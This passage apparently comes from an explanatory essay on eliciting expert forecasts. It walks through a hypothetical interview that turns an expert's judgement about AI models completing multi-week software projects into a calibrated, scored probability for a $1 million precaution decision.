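Suppose the company with the $1 million precaution sends an interviewer to the expert who took the practice test. The interviewer has an hour, about as long as McCaslin and colleagues found experts were happy to give. He has already sent her a summary of recent test results so that she doesn't rely only on what she remembers best.

The interviewer starts with a series of milestones, each a software project of a certain length. For each one, he asks the expert whether she would be surprised if a model completed it unaided by 31 December 2027, and whether she would be surprised if no model did. He shuffles the milestones so that she doesn't just continue a pattern. The last column uses her practice results, assuming that they apply to both questions.

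| Length of project | Would success be surprising? | Would failure be surprising? | Implied credence in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | No | Yes | At least 75% |
| One week | No | Yes | At least 75% |
| Two weeks | No | No | 20% to 80% |
| Four weeks | Yes | No | At most 25% |
| Three months | Yes | No | At most 25% |

The company's precaution is against four-week projects, and "at most 25%" could still mean 1%, which is below the company's 5% threshold, so the interviewer needs to ask more. If the precaution were against two-week projects, the interviewer could almost stop here, because at least 20% is well above the threshold.

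The expert's answer about whether a model would succeed changes when the project goes from two weeks to four, so the interviewer asks her what is different about the longer project. He doesn't suggest a reason, and waits for her to answer. She says that in a four-week project, a model has to work with decisions it made in the first week, and current models often forget why they made them, which is a claim someone else can check.

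#### Writing the terms

The interviewer now writes resolution criteria for the four-week rung. As before, he starts with a panel's list of projects and tests that the model hasn't seen. The list has ten projects, and the expert asks how many a model has to complete. He had meant one, but she had imagined a model that could do most of them. They agree on five, with one attempt at each and no human help.

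Like McCaslin and colleagues' question writers, the interviewer looks for cases in which the question would resolve the wrong way. A model might pass because someone had published solutions to the projects, so the panel will keep the list of projects secret. The best model might also not count because its developer never lets anyone test it. The interviewer and the expert decide that only models available to the panel count, and that the company will pay for the tests. Since the terms have changed, he repeats the surprise question, and she answers that success would still surprise her.

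#### Finding the number

He asks for a rough probability, and she says 15%. He then asks about an event that would change her mind, and she picks a model completing five two-week projects by the end of June. She gives that a 40% chance. If it happens, she would give the four-week claim 35%, and if it doesn't, 10%. Together these imply

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 14% + 6% = 20%

This result doesn't match her first guess of 15%. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives a similar example, where thinking through one related event moves an estimate from 10% to 13%, and treats the inconsistency as a sign that the event was worth considering. The calculation isn't necessarily better than the first guess, because any of the three new numbers could be wrong, so the interviewer shows her both figures and asks which she prefers. She thinks 15% was too low, because she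 had forgotten how quickly things could move if the two-week projects went well.

To test this, he asks her to choose between betting on the four-week claim and betting on a lottery with a known chance of winning, such as the wheel. She picks the claim when the lottery's chance is 15%, picks the lottery when it is 25%, and has no preference when it is anywhere from 18% to 22%. He also asks whether she owns shares in an AI company or would lose work if models could do such projects, since either could distort her choices, but neither applies to her.

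Finally, he borrows SHELF's test for limits. He asks her to imagine that it is January 2028 and the panel has announced that a model completed five of the ten projects. He then asks whether she would suspect a mistake. She says she would be surprised but would believe it, which fits a credence of 20%. If she had said that someone must have leaked the tests, he would have asked whether she meant something closer to 1%.

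#### Using and scoring it

She settles on 20%. The precaution would save the company an average of 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million, so it is worth its $1 million price. It would still be worth buying at 18%, so her indecision between 18% and 22% doesn't affect the decision.

The interviewer, who told her at the start that he would score the forecast, records the probability, the date, the exact terms and her reasons. If a model succeeds, her Brier penalty will be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the surprisal 2.3 bits. If none does, they will be 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3 bits. Neither result would show whether she is well calibrated, so he also asks her for probabilities on the other rungs. He asks about each one separately, because people who divide 100% among several categories tend to spread it too evenly. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics, the average probability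 for "less than 60" was 7.7% as one category and 10.4% in total when he split it in two.
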